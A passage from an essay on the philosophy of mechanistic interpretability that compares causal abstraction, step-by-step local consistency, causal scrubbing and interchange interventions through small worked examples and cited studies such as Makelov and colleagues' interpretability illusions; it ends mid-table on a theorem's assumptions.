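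Buijsman uses "abstract" in another sense, for objects that do not exist in space and time. Reutlinger and Andersen, who discuss this sense separately, find it unclear how an explanation that refers only to such objects could account for an event that might not have happened. If the explanation also refers to a physical thing with the same structure, it may or may not be causal, depending on what the structure represents. For example, a graph can represent causes and effects, but it can also represent the bridges of Königsberg, where its shape gives a non-causal explanation of why nobody could cross every bridge exactly once.

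Whether a network's behaviour needs a causal explanation thus depends partly on what we want explained. A particular computer printing "no" at noon is an event, and explaining it requires some reference to the computer. But the arithmetic completely explains why the hand-built network gives "no" for 1, 1, 0, 1, since this is a fact about the network's formulas. Buijsman takes explainable AI to be about facts of this second kind. This fits causal abstraction fairly well, because researchers expect an alignment map to remain correct when they load the same weights onto another machine. It does not fit the case of an engineer trying to find out why one machine gave a different answer from all the others.

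Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, defends the opposite view for the whole field. He divides requests for explanation into questions about the data, the model and particular decisions, and argues that a complete answer to all of them requires the true causal model. His proof defines a correct answer as one that agrees with that model, and assumes that any two different models give different answers to at least one question. It follows almost immediately that anyone with the wrong model will answer some question incorrectly.

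Karimi anticipates the complaint that this is a tautology, and replies that the theorem sets an ideal, like the best possible classifier with which statisticians compare real ones. That ideal can be useful, but it does not show that a network's internal dependencies are causal. For questions about the model, we could replace "true causal model" with "true computational graph" and the argument would work equally well. Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability as exact causal discovery on the computation graph, and Buijsman could accept this description if the word "causal" were removed.

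An explanation is harder to keep non-causal when people want to act on it. Suppose a lending network would have approved an application if the applicant's income had been higher. That is a fact about the function the network computes, and Buijsman's account covers it. But the applicant may be able to earn more only by changing jobs, which would also reduce her time with her current employer, another of the network's inputs. The lender can tell her whether a new job would get her the loan only if it knows both how changing jobs would affect her circumstances and how the network's output depends on its inputs.

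## Comparing two descriptions step by step without interventions

A causal model without loops or chance is the same mathematical object as a computational graph. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) make this point in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, and conclude that "the difference is only one of terminology and framing". Engineers use the term "ablation" for what causal modellers call an intervention, meaning that they overwrite or remove an activation to see what changes.

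The claim is true of the formalism, but it doesn't show whether a network contains causes, since the same graph could describe a power station or a long division. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* notes that any neural network is a causal model "in a purely formal way", and treats whether its causal variables are interesting or interpretable as a separate question. Still, if causal and non-causal descriptions differ only in wording, we should be able to define a successful abstraction without using causal words. Jenner and colleagues describe such a definition, which they call locally consistent abstraction.

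### One step at a time

Causal abstraction compares whole runs, in which one changes something and looks at everything that follows. Local consistency compares single steps. A step in the network computes one activation from others, and the simpler model has a matching step. We can carry out the network's step and translate the result, or we can translate the values that the step starts from and carry out the simpler model's step. Both must give the same value. If *g* is the network's step, *f* the matching step, τ the alignment map and *v* the values that the network's step receives, then

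$$\tau(g(v))=f(\tau(v)).$$

The equation must hold for every step of the simpler model. If *v* includes activations that the simpler model leaves out, τ drops them, and the equation must hold whatever their values are. τ must also leave the final output unchanged. Otherwise, a τ that mapped every output to "yes" would match any network to a model that always outputs "yes".

Suppose a small network judges whether a price lies between two bounds, which was also Alpaca's task. Unit *a* is 1 if the price is above the lower bound and 0 if not, and unit *b* is 1 if the price is below the upper bound and 0 if not. The network then computes

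$$s=a+b-1,\qquad \text{answer}=|s|,$$

where an answer of 1 means yes and 0 means no. The hypothesis is that the network answers yes when both checks succeed. The map translates *s* = 1 into "both succeeded" and any other value into "not both".

| *a*, *b* | *s* | Network's answer | Answer if both checks must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | 0 | no | no |
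| 0, 0 | −1 | yes | no |

If the bounds are in the right order, no price can fail both checks, so no ordinary prompt produces the last row. In the other rows, every step satisfies the equation. In the last row, the step that computes *s* still satisfies it, because −1 translates into "not both". But the next step fails. The network outputs yes whenever the two checks agree, so it turns −1 into yes, while the simpler model turns "not both" into no. Translating −1 as "both succeeded" wouldn't help, because then the step that computes *s* would fail.

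### Why matching every step is enough

Jenner and colleagues remark that exact local consistency "on all possible inputs" implies the global match that causal abstraction requires. The proof is short.

Suppose every step satisfies the equation for every set of values it could receive. An intervention on the network sets some activations to constants. The matching intervention on the simpler model sets the corresponding variables to the translated constants and leaves out activations that have no counterpart. We want to show that, for any input and any such pair of interventions, each variable in the simpler model has the translated value of its counterpart in the network.

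The simpler model's graph has no loops, so we can go through its variables in an order that puts each one after its parents, the variables its function depends on. The input variables match because we translated them. Suppose that all the parents of a later variable *X* match.

If the intervention sets *X*'s counterpart to a constant *c*, the matching intervention sets *X* to τ(*c*), so *X* matches too. Otherwise, both models compute the value as usual. The network's step receives values *v* and returns *g*(*v*), which translates into τ(*g*(*v*)). By local consistency, this equals *f*(τ(*v*)). Because the parents match, *X*'s function receives τ(*v*) in the simpler model, so *X* has the value *f*(τ(*v*)). The same argument applies to each later variable, up to the output.

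The converse also holds in this simple setting, where each variable corresponds to one activation. If the models match under every intervention, we can set everything a step depends on to any values and look at the result one step later, which gives the local equation.

The proof requires the equation to hold for every value of *v* that an intervention produces, including any that never occur in ordinary runs. "All possible inputs" must therefore mean every input a single step could receive, not just every input to the network. For example, the price network satisfies the local equation on every ordinary prompt, but the two models disagree when an intervention makes both checks fail.

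### What remains of the counterfactual

Local consistency still has counterfactual content. Checking the price network's last step at *s* = −1 means asking what the network would answer if both checks failed. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that computing a step from given values is equivalent to intervening on everything the step depends on. They add that one can describe it without the language of causality.

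They are right about the language, and this helps Buijsman's non-causal reading. The absolute value of −1 is 1 whether or not any prompt makes *s* equal to −1. We only ask what the next step returns for a given number, so the earlier puzzle about what else would change if ReLU(0) were 1 doesn't arise.

Comparing two descriptions step by step still requires two of the formal assumptions behind causal abstraction. Each step's output depends on its input, not the reverse, and we must be able to evaluate each step separately from the rest.

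We still have to decide which values are possible. As with interventions, the three-gate circuit matches the hand-built network only if we exclude the state in which *H*₁ and *H*₂ are both 1.

The idea of translating before or after a step is much older than its use on neural networks. *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* applies it to change over time: one can let the world change and then simplify the result, or simplify the world first and let the simplified model change. Jenner and colleagues compare the idea with bisimulation and abstract interpretation, two methods for relating programs or simplifying their analysis, and note that the original definition also covered Turing machines. In computer science, the equation describes how two processes correspond but does not specify whether either is causal.

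### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that intervenes on the network but not on the simpler model. Researchers hypothesize which parts of the network matter and what each represents, then replace activations in ways that should not affect performance if the hypothesis is correct.

For example, a hypothesis might say that a unit checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. This is true of both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the unit's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. Units that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive their activations from a randomly chosen input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and gives each path through the network its own copy of the input. A unit that feeds two others can therefore send them values from two different inputs, which an ordinary interchange intervention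 cannot do. Geiger and colleagues nonetheless include causal scrubbing among the methods unified by their theory of causal abstraction.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance. The hypothesis concerned three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. A score of 100 per cent means that the replacements did not increase the network's loss, a measure of its errors, and 0 means that the loss was as high as if the correct answers had been shuffled. The hypothesis scored 84 or 88 per cent when it specified where only some of the heads got their information, and 72 per cent when it did so for all three. Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, later wrote that the project's main contribution was its negative results about interpretability, which helped persuade the team to stop working in the field.

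A hypothesis can score high without being informative. For example, the hypothesis that every unit matters and stores everything it receives rules out all replacements, so it always passes.

### Where the tests disagree

Nobody can check every value that a step in a large network could receive, so researchers use activations from a sample of inputs. Jenner and colleagues show that the tests then give different results. The table shows their results for three false or incomplete hypotheses about small networks. The interchange column shows the results when researchers compare only the final outputs, as they do when they calculate interchange intervention accuracy.

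| Hypothesis | Every step, all values | Every step, ordinary inputs | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price network requires both checks to succeed | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| One of two duplicate units alone supplies a sum | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| An unused unit holds a product | fails | fails | passes | passes |

The price network's last step computes |*s*|, which equals ReLU(*s*) + ReLU(−*s*). If a separate unit computes ReLU(−*s*), it is 0 on every ordinary prompt, so a hypothesis that treats it as constant passes a step-by-step comparison on those prompts. An interchange intervention can activate the unit by taking *a* from a prompt where the price is too low and *b* from one where it is too high. The network then answers yes, although the hypothesis predicts no. Causal scrubbing never produces this combination, because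 its replacements for *a* and *b* always match the results of both price checks on some actual prompt.

The interchange test correctly identifies how the network combines the two checks, which can matter in ordinary use. If someone enters the bounds in the wrong order and asks whether 5 is between 8 and 2, both checks fail and the network outputs yes. The simpler account is enough for someone who cares only about correctly ordered bounds. It may even be preferable for detecting anomalies, where researchers learn an explanation from normal inputs and look for new inputs on which it fails. An explanation without the constant unit would fail on the reversed bounds and so flag them.

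But interchange interventions reveal such a unit only if the network computes it from values that an exchange can combine in a new way. If the unit instead responded directly to negative prices and the sample contained none, every exchange would leave it at 0, and no test on that sample would reveal it.

Suppose a network contains a duplicated circuit, in which two units, *c*₁ and *c*₂, both compute *x* + *y*, and the output is their average. According to the hypothesis, *c*₁ alone supplies the output. On the input (1, 2), both units and the output are 3, so the hypothesis passes a step-by-step check. If we then set *c*₁ to 9, the value it has on the input (4, 5), the output becomes (9 + 3)/2 = 6, while the hypothesis predicts 9. Causal scrubbing also exposes the error, because it replaces the value of the supposedly unimportant *c*₂ with its value from a random input.

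The hypothesis would also fail a step-by-step check that took *c*₁ and *c*₂ from different inputs, an option Jenner and colleagues describe. The network does add *x* and *y*, but its output depends on two units rather than the one in the hypothesis. An engineer who corrected an error in *c*₁ alone would remove only half of it from the output. Jenner, writing for himself, is less sure that a second copy matters if we care only about actual inputs. On those inputs, the output does always equal *c*₁. The verdict depends on whether we want to know what the network computes or which parts it uses.

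Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing can miss an error in a part of the simpler model that does not affect the output. The earlier addition network has a unit *L*₂ that holds *x* + *y* but has a weight of zero. Suppose someone adds a variable for the product of *x* and *y* to an otherwise correct simpler model, matches it to *L*₂, and says that it does not affect the output. Exchanging the values of *L*₂ and the matched variable leaves the output of both models unchanged, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. The hypothesis passes causal scrubbing for the same reason.

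The hypothesis fails the step-by-step check on two ordinary inputs. When *x* and *y* are 1 and 3, *L*₂ is 4 and the product is 3. When they are both 2, *L*₂ is again 4 but the product is 4. No map can translate the same activation into both 3 and 4, so we can tell from recorded activations alone that the hypothesis is false. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy does not guarantee a causal abstraction when the simpler model has several intermediate variables. Jenner and colleagues note that an earlier proof by Geiger and colleagues covers only models reduced to one such variable.

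However, a step-by-step check on ordinary inputs cannot distinguish *L*₂ from *L*₃, and neither can a probe. The false hypothesis that the output depends on *L*₂ instead of *L*₃ would therefore also pass the check.

Tests that look only at outputs can also miss errors if they change too few values at once. In another example from Jenner and colleagues, five units each check whether a number is from 5 to 10, and the network follows the majority. Under a false hypothesis, two units check only the lower limit, two check only the upper limit and one checks both, and the network needs at least four yes votes. Changing one vote never changes the answer in either model. But if the number is 7 and we give the two supposed lower-limit units their values for the number 1, three yes votes remain, so the network answers yes while the hypothesis predicts no. Comparing intermediate values reveals the mistake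 without changing any votes, because a unit that supposedly checks only the lower limit gives the same "no" for 18 as for 1, although 18 is above that limit.

The tests can also give different results for how good an approximation is. Jenner and colleagues imagine a low-level model that simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and a simpler model that does the same with 32-bit numbers. A double pendulum is chaotic, so tiny rounding errors eventually lead to very different positions. Each step is still almost correct, so the step-by-step error is small. The step-by-step error is the better measure for understanding how the simulation works, but it would mislead someone who wanted to predict where the pendulum ends up.

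### Abstraction beyond causal models

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* extends the rule about translating before or after to compositional models, a wider class that includes causal models. A compositional model consists of components that one can connect in a diagram, with a process assigned to each. It also has a set of queries, the questions people use it to answer. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if each of its queries matches a query in the detailed model and the rule holds for that pair.

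The general definition therefore does not require arrows to stand for causes. How much the models must have in common depends on the queries. If the queries concern only the final output for each input, two models can match even if their intermediate steps are completely different. Queries about setting variables lead to constructive abstraction if the values can be arbitrary, or to the weaker interchange version if the values are taken from other inputs.

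Even a query about setting a variable does not need a causal interpretation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* calls the essence of such a query "purely syntactic", because we delete the variable's function and treat the variable as another input. In the price network, we remove the formula for *s*, treat the answer as a function of *s*, and evaluate that function at −1.

The paper also introduces component-level abstraction, which applies the rule to individual components and so resembles local consistency. One component of the simpler model may correspond to a whole diagram of components in the detailed one. For causal models, component-level abstraction is a stronger condition than constructive abstraction.

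The wider class includes quantum circuits, and the paper takes first steps towards explaining them with classical causal models. An ordinary causal model can copy a variable's value to every function that uses it, but quantum processes have no general way to copy values, so abstraction doesn't require structural causal models in particular. It may still depend on causation, because a quantum circuit can also describe a physical process that an experimenter manipulates and measures. The definition applies to models with or without a causal interpretation, so meeting it doesn't show which kind of model a neural network is.

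## Two inputs that always agree: passing the test with the wrong cause

A researcher can match a network to a simpler model on every test and still point to the wrong part of the network. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen gives an example with only five variables. Jørgensen also co-wrote the paper with the dialogue between Omar and Sofia.

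### A chain that starts from the wrong input

The network in the puzzle has two inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, each 0 or 1. *X*₃ copies *X*₁, and the output *X*₅ copies *X*₃. Neither *X*₂ nor the remaining variable, *X*₄, affects the output. But the two inputs always have the same value, so the network only receives (0, 0) or (1, 1).

A loan form could ask twice whether the applicant has a job and block submission unless the two answers match, while the network that decides on the loan uses only the first answer.

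The high-level model is a chain in which *Y*₂ copies *Y*₁ and *Y*₃ copies *Y*₂. If *Y*₁ stands for *X*₁, the chain is a fair summary of the network. Jørgensen instead lets *Y*₁ stand for *X*₂, *Y*₂ for *X*₃ and *Y*₃ for *X*₅, so the second answer on the form appears to determine the decision. The table compares the two models under this mapping.

| Input *X*₁, *X*₂ | Intervention | Network: *X*₂, *X*₃, *X*₅ | Chain: *Y*₁, *Y*₂, *Y*₃ |
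|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | set *X*₃ and *Y*₂ to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | set *X*₃ and *Y*₂ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The models agree in the first four rows, which cover every case where the inputs are equal. In the last row, the network outputs 1 because *X*₁ is 1, but the chain starts from *X*₂ and predicts 0.

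Jørgensen thinks that calling the chain a valid abstraction as long as the last row never occurs misses the purpose of mechanistic interpretability. The purpose is to find out how an algorithm works and then, perhaps, to predict what it will do on new inputs. Knowing that a network adds two numbers lets us predict its output for any pair, whereas the chain gives a wrong prediction as soon as the inputs differ.

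### Which changes to the inputs each definition allows

The chain fails if we start from (0, 0) and set *X*₂ alone to 1. The network's output stays at 0, but the chain with *Y*₁ set to 1 predicts 1. The puzzle therefore arises only if this intervention is left off the list.

Geiger and colleagues treat giving a model an input as an intervention on its input variables. The rule that the inputs always agree therefore restricts the list of interventions and is not part of the model. Their definitions differ in how much of this restriction they allow.

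| Version | Interventions on the inputs | Result for the chain from *X*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Any suitable list that the researcher chooses | Passes if the list always sets both inputs to the same value |
| Constructive abstraction, *Y*₁ matched to *X*₂ alone | *X*₂ alone | Fails |
| Constructive abstraction, *Y*₁ matched to both inputs | Both together, for the pairs of values that the map translates | Passes if the map covers only (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
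| Interchange interventions | Complete inputs | Passes on equal inputs, fails if (1, 0) is possible |

Jørgensen is right that his argument applies to exact transformation. Under that definition, a researcher can restrict the list of interventions to those on *X*₃ and *X*₅ and those that set the two inputs together. Such a list satisfies the rules of an intervention algebra, since one can treat the pair of inputs as a single variable with two values.

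Constructive abstraction is stricter because the list of interventions must include every setting of a complete cluster that the map can translate. If *X*₂ is the whole cluster for *Y*₁, the list includes setting *X*₂ alone, and the chain fails. *X*₁ is then an ignored variable, and the listed interventions never set ignored variables, so a researcher could not set the two inputs together.

Saving the chain requires putting both inputs in the cluster for *Y*₁ and leaving the map undefined for unequal pairs. A footnote in Jørgensen's post allows something similar, treating the two inputs as one node. But "take the value of *X*₂" and "take the value of *X*₁" are then the same function, because they agree on both permitted pairs. The formal result is only that the pair of inputs determines the output, which is true. The claim that *X*₂ causes the output comes from the label a researcher puts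 on the map.

In interchange experiments, researchers replace only hidden activations, so they never set *X*₂ on its own. Running the network on (1, 0) has the same effect, if that is a possible input. *X*₃ is 1 on both (1, 1) and (1, 0), but according to the chain, *Y*₂ should be 1 in one case and 0 in the other. No map can translate the same activation into both values, and Geiger and colleagues note that the abstraction does not hold when this happens. Their worked example uses every combination of shapes as an input, so this kind of mistake could not have gone undetected there.

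Experiments on large models are less thorough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls interventions "input-restricted" if they use only values the network produces on some input or after other such interventions, and describes this as the version practitioners typically use. If every test prompt comes from one template, features of the prompts may always agree without anyone planning it. Interchange intervention accuracy would be 100 per cent on the puzzle's equal inputs. If one input in a hundred were unequal, the chain would still be right in 99 per cent of ordinary runs. Sorting the inputs by which exchanges succeed, as Li and colleagues do, cannot reveal the error when the inputs are always equal, because no exchange fails. A step-by-step comparison would reveal the error only if it included values that never occur together.

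### What readers of the post replied

One commenter asked whether causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. Suppose we add an input that normally does nothing to any network with any abstraction. We can then build a second network that behaves identically on every input tested so far but adds 1 to its output when the extra input takes a new value. The abstraction fits both networks on the tested inputs but fails for the second network at the new value.

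Jørgensen agreed, offered a similar construction of his own, and said it was unsurprising. He thought interpretability researchers should work out which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. His complaint, however, was that causal abstraction can misdescribe the mechanism even on the old inputs. He had not expected it to guarantee correct predictions on new ones.

Another comment proposed adding to the chain the explicit condition that *X*₁ equals *X*₂. The commenter argued that trained models often use mechanisms that work on almost all inputs, and that we would still like to explain the typical case even though exceptions are easy to construct. Jørgensen replied that the condition would make the predictions correct, but that correct predictions would not make the chain a good mechanistic explanation of the network on those inputs.

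Stating the condition is still useful, because people then know not to rely on the chain where the condition doesn't hold. But under that condition, a chain from *X*₁ and a chain from *X*₂ give exactly the same predictions, even though only one of them describes the network correctly. They differ in what they imply the network would do if the condition were broken. In the puzzle, we know which chain is correct because the formula for *X*₃ contains *X*₁ and not *X*₂. A mathematician can see this from the formula without deciding whether inputs are causes.

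### Opening a route that the network does not use

The chain passes because the experimenter never separates two inputs that always agree. An experimenter who separates things too freely can also get a misleading result. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe exchanges that change a network's output exactly as predicted, but through a route that carries no signal in ordinary runs.

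Their smallest example takes one number *x*, computes three hidden activations, and returns *x* again:

$$h=(x,\;0,\;x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

The signal appears to travel through *h*₃. The first activation, *h*₁, also holds *x* but has a weight of zero, like *L*₂ in the addition network. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The second, *h*₂, has a weight of 2 but is 0 on every input. They call it dormant because changing it could affect the output, but swapping in its value from another input never does.

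Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in activations from a run on 5. The output stays at 1 whether we copy *h*₁, *h*₂ (which is 0 in both runs), or both. If we plot *h*₁ and *h*₂ as the axes of a plane, the original run is at (1, 0) and the other run is at (5, 0). As in the earlier example with two neurons, we can rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate measures *h*₁ + *h*₂ and the other measures *h*₁ − *h*₂. Both new coordinates are 1 in the original run and 5 in the other.

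If we copy only the sum, it becomes 5 while the difference stays at 1. The two activations must then be 3 and 2, which gives

$$y=0\cdot 3+2\cdot 2+1\cdot 1=5.$$

The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although *h*₃ is still 1. The information about the input came from the disconnected activation, and rotating the axes transferred some of it to the dormant activation. Copying one direction in the plane therefore produces behavior that copying the whole plane cannot.

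Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small when the model had to name the person who appears only once in a sentence. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use that signal to attend to the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The MLP in layer 8, a block of ordinary hidden units, lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

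The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this MLP layer and another in the residual stream. They then copied the activation along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The first three rows of the table give the average share of the model's preference for the right name that disappeared. A value above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the aim of the copying.

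| What they copied | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |
| Answers that changed when they copied the direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

In the MLP layer, copying one direction removed almost half of the preference, while copying everything slightly strengthened it. The direction also lost most of its effect without the part that cannot influence later layers. In the residual stream, copying worked in all three cases. The part treated as disconnected there is the part that three of the later heads do not read, which is only an approximation.

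MLP layers can contain many such directions. This one has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to believe that the search finds something the model learned.

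The direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, so by the usual measure few people would have mistaken it for the cause. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, and that three such parts together would reliably change the answer. Their experiments on factual knowledge are more worrying, because a single direction was enough to change answers. They could make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", although copying the entire layer had a negligible effect.

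They connect this with a puzzle about ROME, a method that changes a fact in a language model by slightly altering the weights of one layer. Hase and colleagues had found that such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that changing the activations along a single direction can often approximate an edit. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the effect almost disappeared. An edit can succeed by opening a new route, so its success is poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

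### The dispute over what counts as an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also be "illusions" in the technical sense, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues found in practice are artifacts of how they trained and evaluated their interventions.

The small network supports the first objection. Nobody doubts that *h*₃ is a good place to find *x*, but we can write its direction as a sum of two others:

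$$(0,0,3)=(1,-1,2)+(-1,1,1).$$

The direction (1, −1, 2) is disconnected, because moving along it changes the output by 0 − 2 + 2 = 0. The direction (−1, 1, 1) is dormant, because the coordinate along it is −*x* + 0 + *x* = 0 on every input, although moving along it would change the output. *h*₃ is therefore a disconnected direction plus a dormant one, like the suspicious diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in this network, because a rotation can swap the diagonal and *h*₃. They argue that real networks are different because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. One can also describe the MLP layer as containing two directions that each carry the signal but cancel each other out. But their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating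 components would then contain such a pair, which they find implausible.

On the charge about training, they had already tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects and wording. That makes simple memorisation unlikely, though it doesn't rule out other artifacts. They also report that the search overfit when trained on only a few names.

The first objection seems to me the deeper one

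The disagreement concerns which variables we are entitled to use. Geiger and colleagues want the theory to allow any decomposition of a network into separately changeable features, and they rely on experiments to show which are useful. Makelov and colleagues think the boundaries between components limit the choice. If we treat the network only as a function, we have no reason to respect those boundaries, but an engineer who can replace or retrain one layer at a time has an obvious reason to.

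### States that a network never enters on its own

The concern that an intervention might put a network into an abnormal state predates this dispute. *The Hittite problem* (Arora, 2023) discusses zero ablation, in which researchers set activations to zero. Nobody knows in advance what a zero means inside a network, and some other value might represent "no information". A changed output may then show only that the network has received a value it never learned to handle.

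The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi et al., 2026) makes the more general point that an observed effect may reflect the intervention procedure itself. Restricting experiments to values that occur in ordinary runs, roughly as the input-restricted definition does, would not have excluded the diagonal exchange. Each value occurs in an ordinary run, since the sum of *h*₁ and *h*₂ is 5 when the input is 5 and their difference is 1 when the input is 1. Only the combination is abnormal, because it requires *h*₂ to equal 2, which no input produces.

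Researchers also cannot simply avoid abnormal combinations, because in Jørgensen's puzzle (1, 0) is abnormal too, and only that kind of input shows that *X*₂ is irrelevant. Both experiments give correct information about the formulas. Setting *X*₂ alone shows that the output does not depend on it, and the diagonal exchange shows that *h*₂ has a weight that could matter. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the diagonal exchange that *h*₂ carries the signal in ordinary runs.

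### What would change the output and what produced it

Interpretability researchers often move from a claim about dependence, that changing a variable would change the output, to a claim about what philosophers call actual causation, that the variable produced the output in one particular run.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes two common tests. A component is necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove it, and sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour. Researchers test sufficiency with interchange interventions. The diagonal in the small network does well on both tests. Copying it changed the output to 5, which is evidence that it is sufficient. To test necessity, we can run the network on 1 and set the sum of *h*₁ and *h*₂ to zero, leaving their difference at 1. The activations become 0.5 and −0.5,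 and the output is −1 + 1 = 0. Yet if we remove both *h*₁ and *h*₂, the output is still 1. A direction can thus be necessary even though removing the whole plane that contains it leaves the output unchanged.

An output can also fail to depend on something we would expect to be its cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses effects with several causes, each sufficient on its own. For example, a network might refuse a request when either of two units is active. If both are active, it will still refuse after a researcher switches off either one. A researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Backup components, which Makelov and colleagues mention as a source of false negatives, create a similar problem. They are normally inactive but take over when researchers disable another component, so the output hardly changes even though the disabled component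 had been producing it.

According to the same paper, dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a score above 600, and a bonus raises one applicant's score from 700 to 750. Her score depends on the bonus, and the approval depends on her score, but she would have been approved without the bonus. So researchers who draw an arrow for each dependence they find cannot assume that a path of arrows from an input to the output means the input made a difference.

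Halpern and Pearl's work on actual causation offers the partial remedy of holding other variables at their actual values while testing one. With the backup held inactive, disabling the main component does change the output. On the input (1, 1) in Jørgensen's puzzle, changing *X*₁ while holding *X*₂ at 1 changes the output, but changing *X*₂ while holding *X*₁ at 1 does not. The test correctly identifies *X*₁, but only by using unequal inputs, which the restricted experiment excluded.

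A definition of actual causation does not settle the case of the diagonal. If the variables are *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, and we consider only values that each takes on some input, the test picks out *h*₃ alone. If the variables are the sum, the difference and *h*₃, the test counts all three as causes, because changing any one of them while holding the others fixed changes the output. So we have to choose the variables before asking what produced an output, and the definition does not specify which ones to use.

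Looking for a physical process does not help much either. When a processor runs the small network in the ordinary way, it multiplies *h*₁ by zero and *h*₃ by one, then adds both results to the total. Physical processes therefore lead from both stored numbers to the output, and the difference between them is the weight.

The kind of claim an explanation needs to make depends on how someone will use it. Someone who wants to predict decisions on valid loan forms can use either answer. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her needs to know which answer the network used, and so does an engineer who plans to drop the rule that the answers must match. A researcher who only wants to steer a language model towards a different name could use a dormant route if it works reliably, but that route would not explain why the model gave the right name before anyone intervened.

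## A proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm

In practice, an alignment map usually groups whole neurons, or rotates a layer's activations and then groups the new coordinates. But the definition of causal abstraction allows a map to stretch and rearrange activations in any way, as long as the original activations can be recovered. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that, under conditions many networks roughly meet, there is a map that matches any given network to any given algorithm for the same task. The definition therefore excludes almost no algorithm for that task.

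A perfect match is therefore no evidence about which algorithm the network uses, unless researchers also restrict how the network can be mapped to the algorithm. It is not obvious that they can use a theory of causation to choose the restrictions.

### A circuit without the right gate

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of a surprising match that is small enough to check by hand. In their original three-gate circuit, *B*₁ and *B*₂ each compare one pair of inputs, and *C* compares the two results. In an alternative circuit, *D*₁ also compares the first pair, but *D*₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs, and *C* copies *D*₂. No gate outputs whether the second pair matches, and *D*₁ has no effect on the answer.

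We can still calculate the missing comparison. The answer is yes when the two comparisons agree, so anyone who knows the answer and one comparison can infer the other. This gives the translation

$$B_1=D_1,\qquad B_2=\mathrm{XNOR}(D_1,D_2),$$

where XNOR again checks whether its inputs are equal. Each setting of *D*₁ and *D*₂ corresponds to exactly one setting of *B*₁ and *B*₂, so one can also translate back.

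Suppose the input is 1, 1, 0, 1 and an experimenter wants to set *B*₁ to 0. The table shows the result in the original circuit, and the results of a smaller and a larger change in the alternative circuit.

| Change to the alternative circuit | *D*₁, *D*₂, *C* | Translated into *B*₁, *B*₂, *C* | Original circuit: *B*₁, *B*₂, *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Set *D*₁ to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
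| Set *D*₁ to 0 and replace *D*₂'s function | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Setting *D*₁ alone leaves the answer unchanged, whereas in the original circuit the answer changes to yes. To match this, the experimenter must also give *D*₂ a new function, which returns 1 when the last two inputs differ. (The paper sets *D*₁ to 1 here, which must be a slip, since its own translation gives *B*₁ the value of *D*₁.) If she has already fixed *B*₂, she must set *D*₂ to a constant instead. With these rules, the match is exact, and the operations combine as the theory requires.

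The alternative circuit meets the definition of implementation that Geiger, Harding and Icard propose. Under their definition, a system implements an algorithm if one can translate the system's variables and then group them so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. Many people would still deny that the circuit runs the original algorithm, because the experimenter gets the right result only by writing into *D*₂ a comparison of the last pair that no gate had output before. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open which translations to permit. A rule that permitted only linear translations would exclude this one, because XNOR is not a linear function.

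### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns input-restricted interventions, which use only values that arise when the network runs. It has five assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images. |
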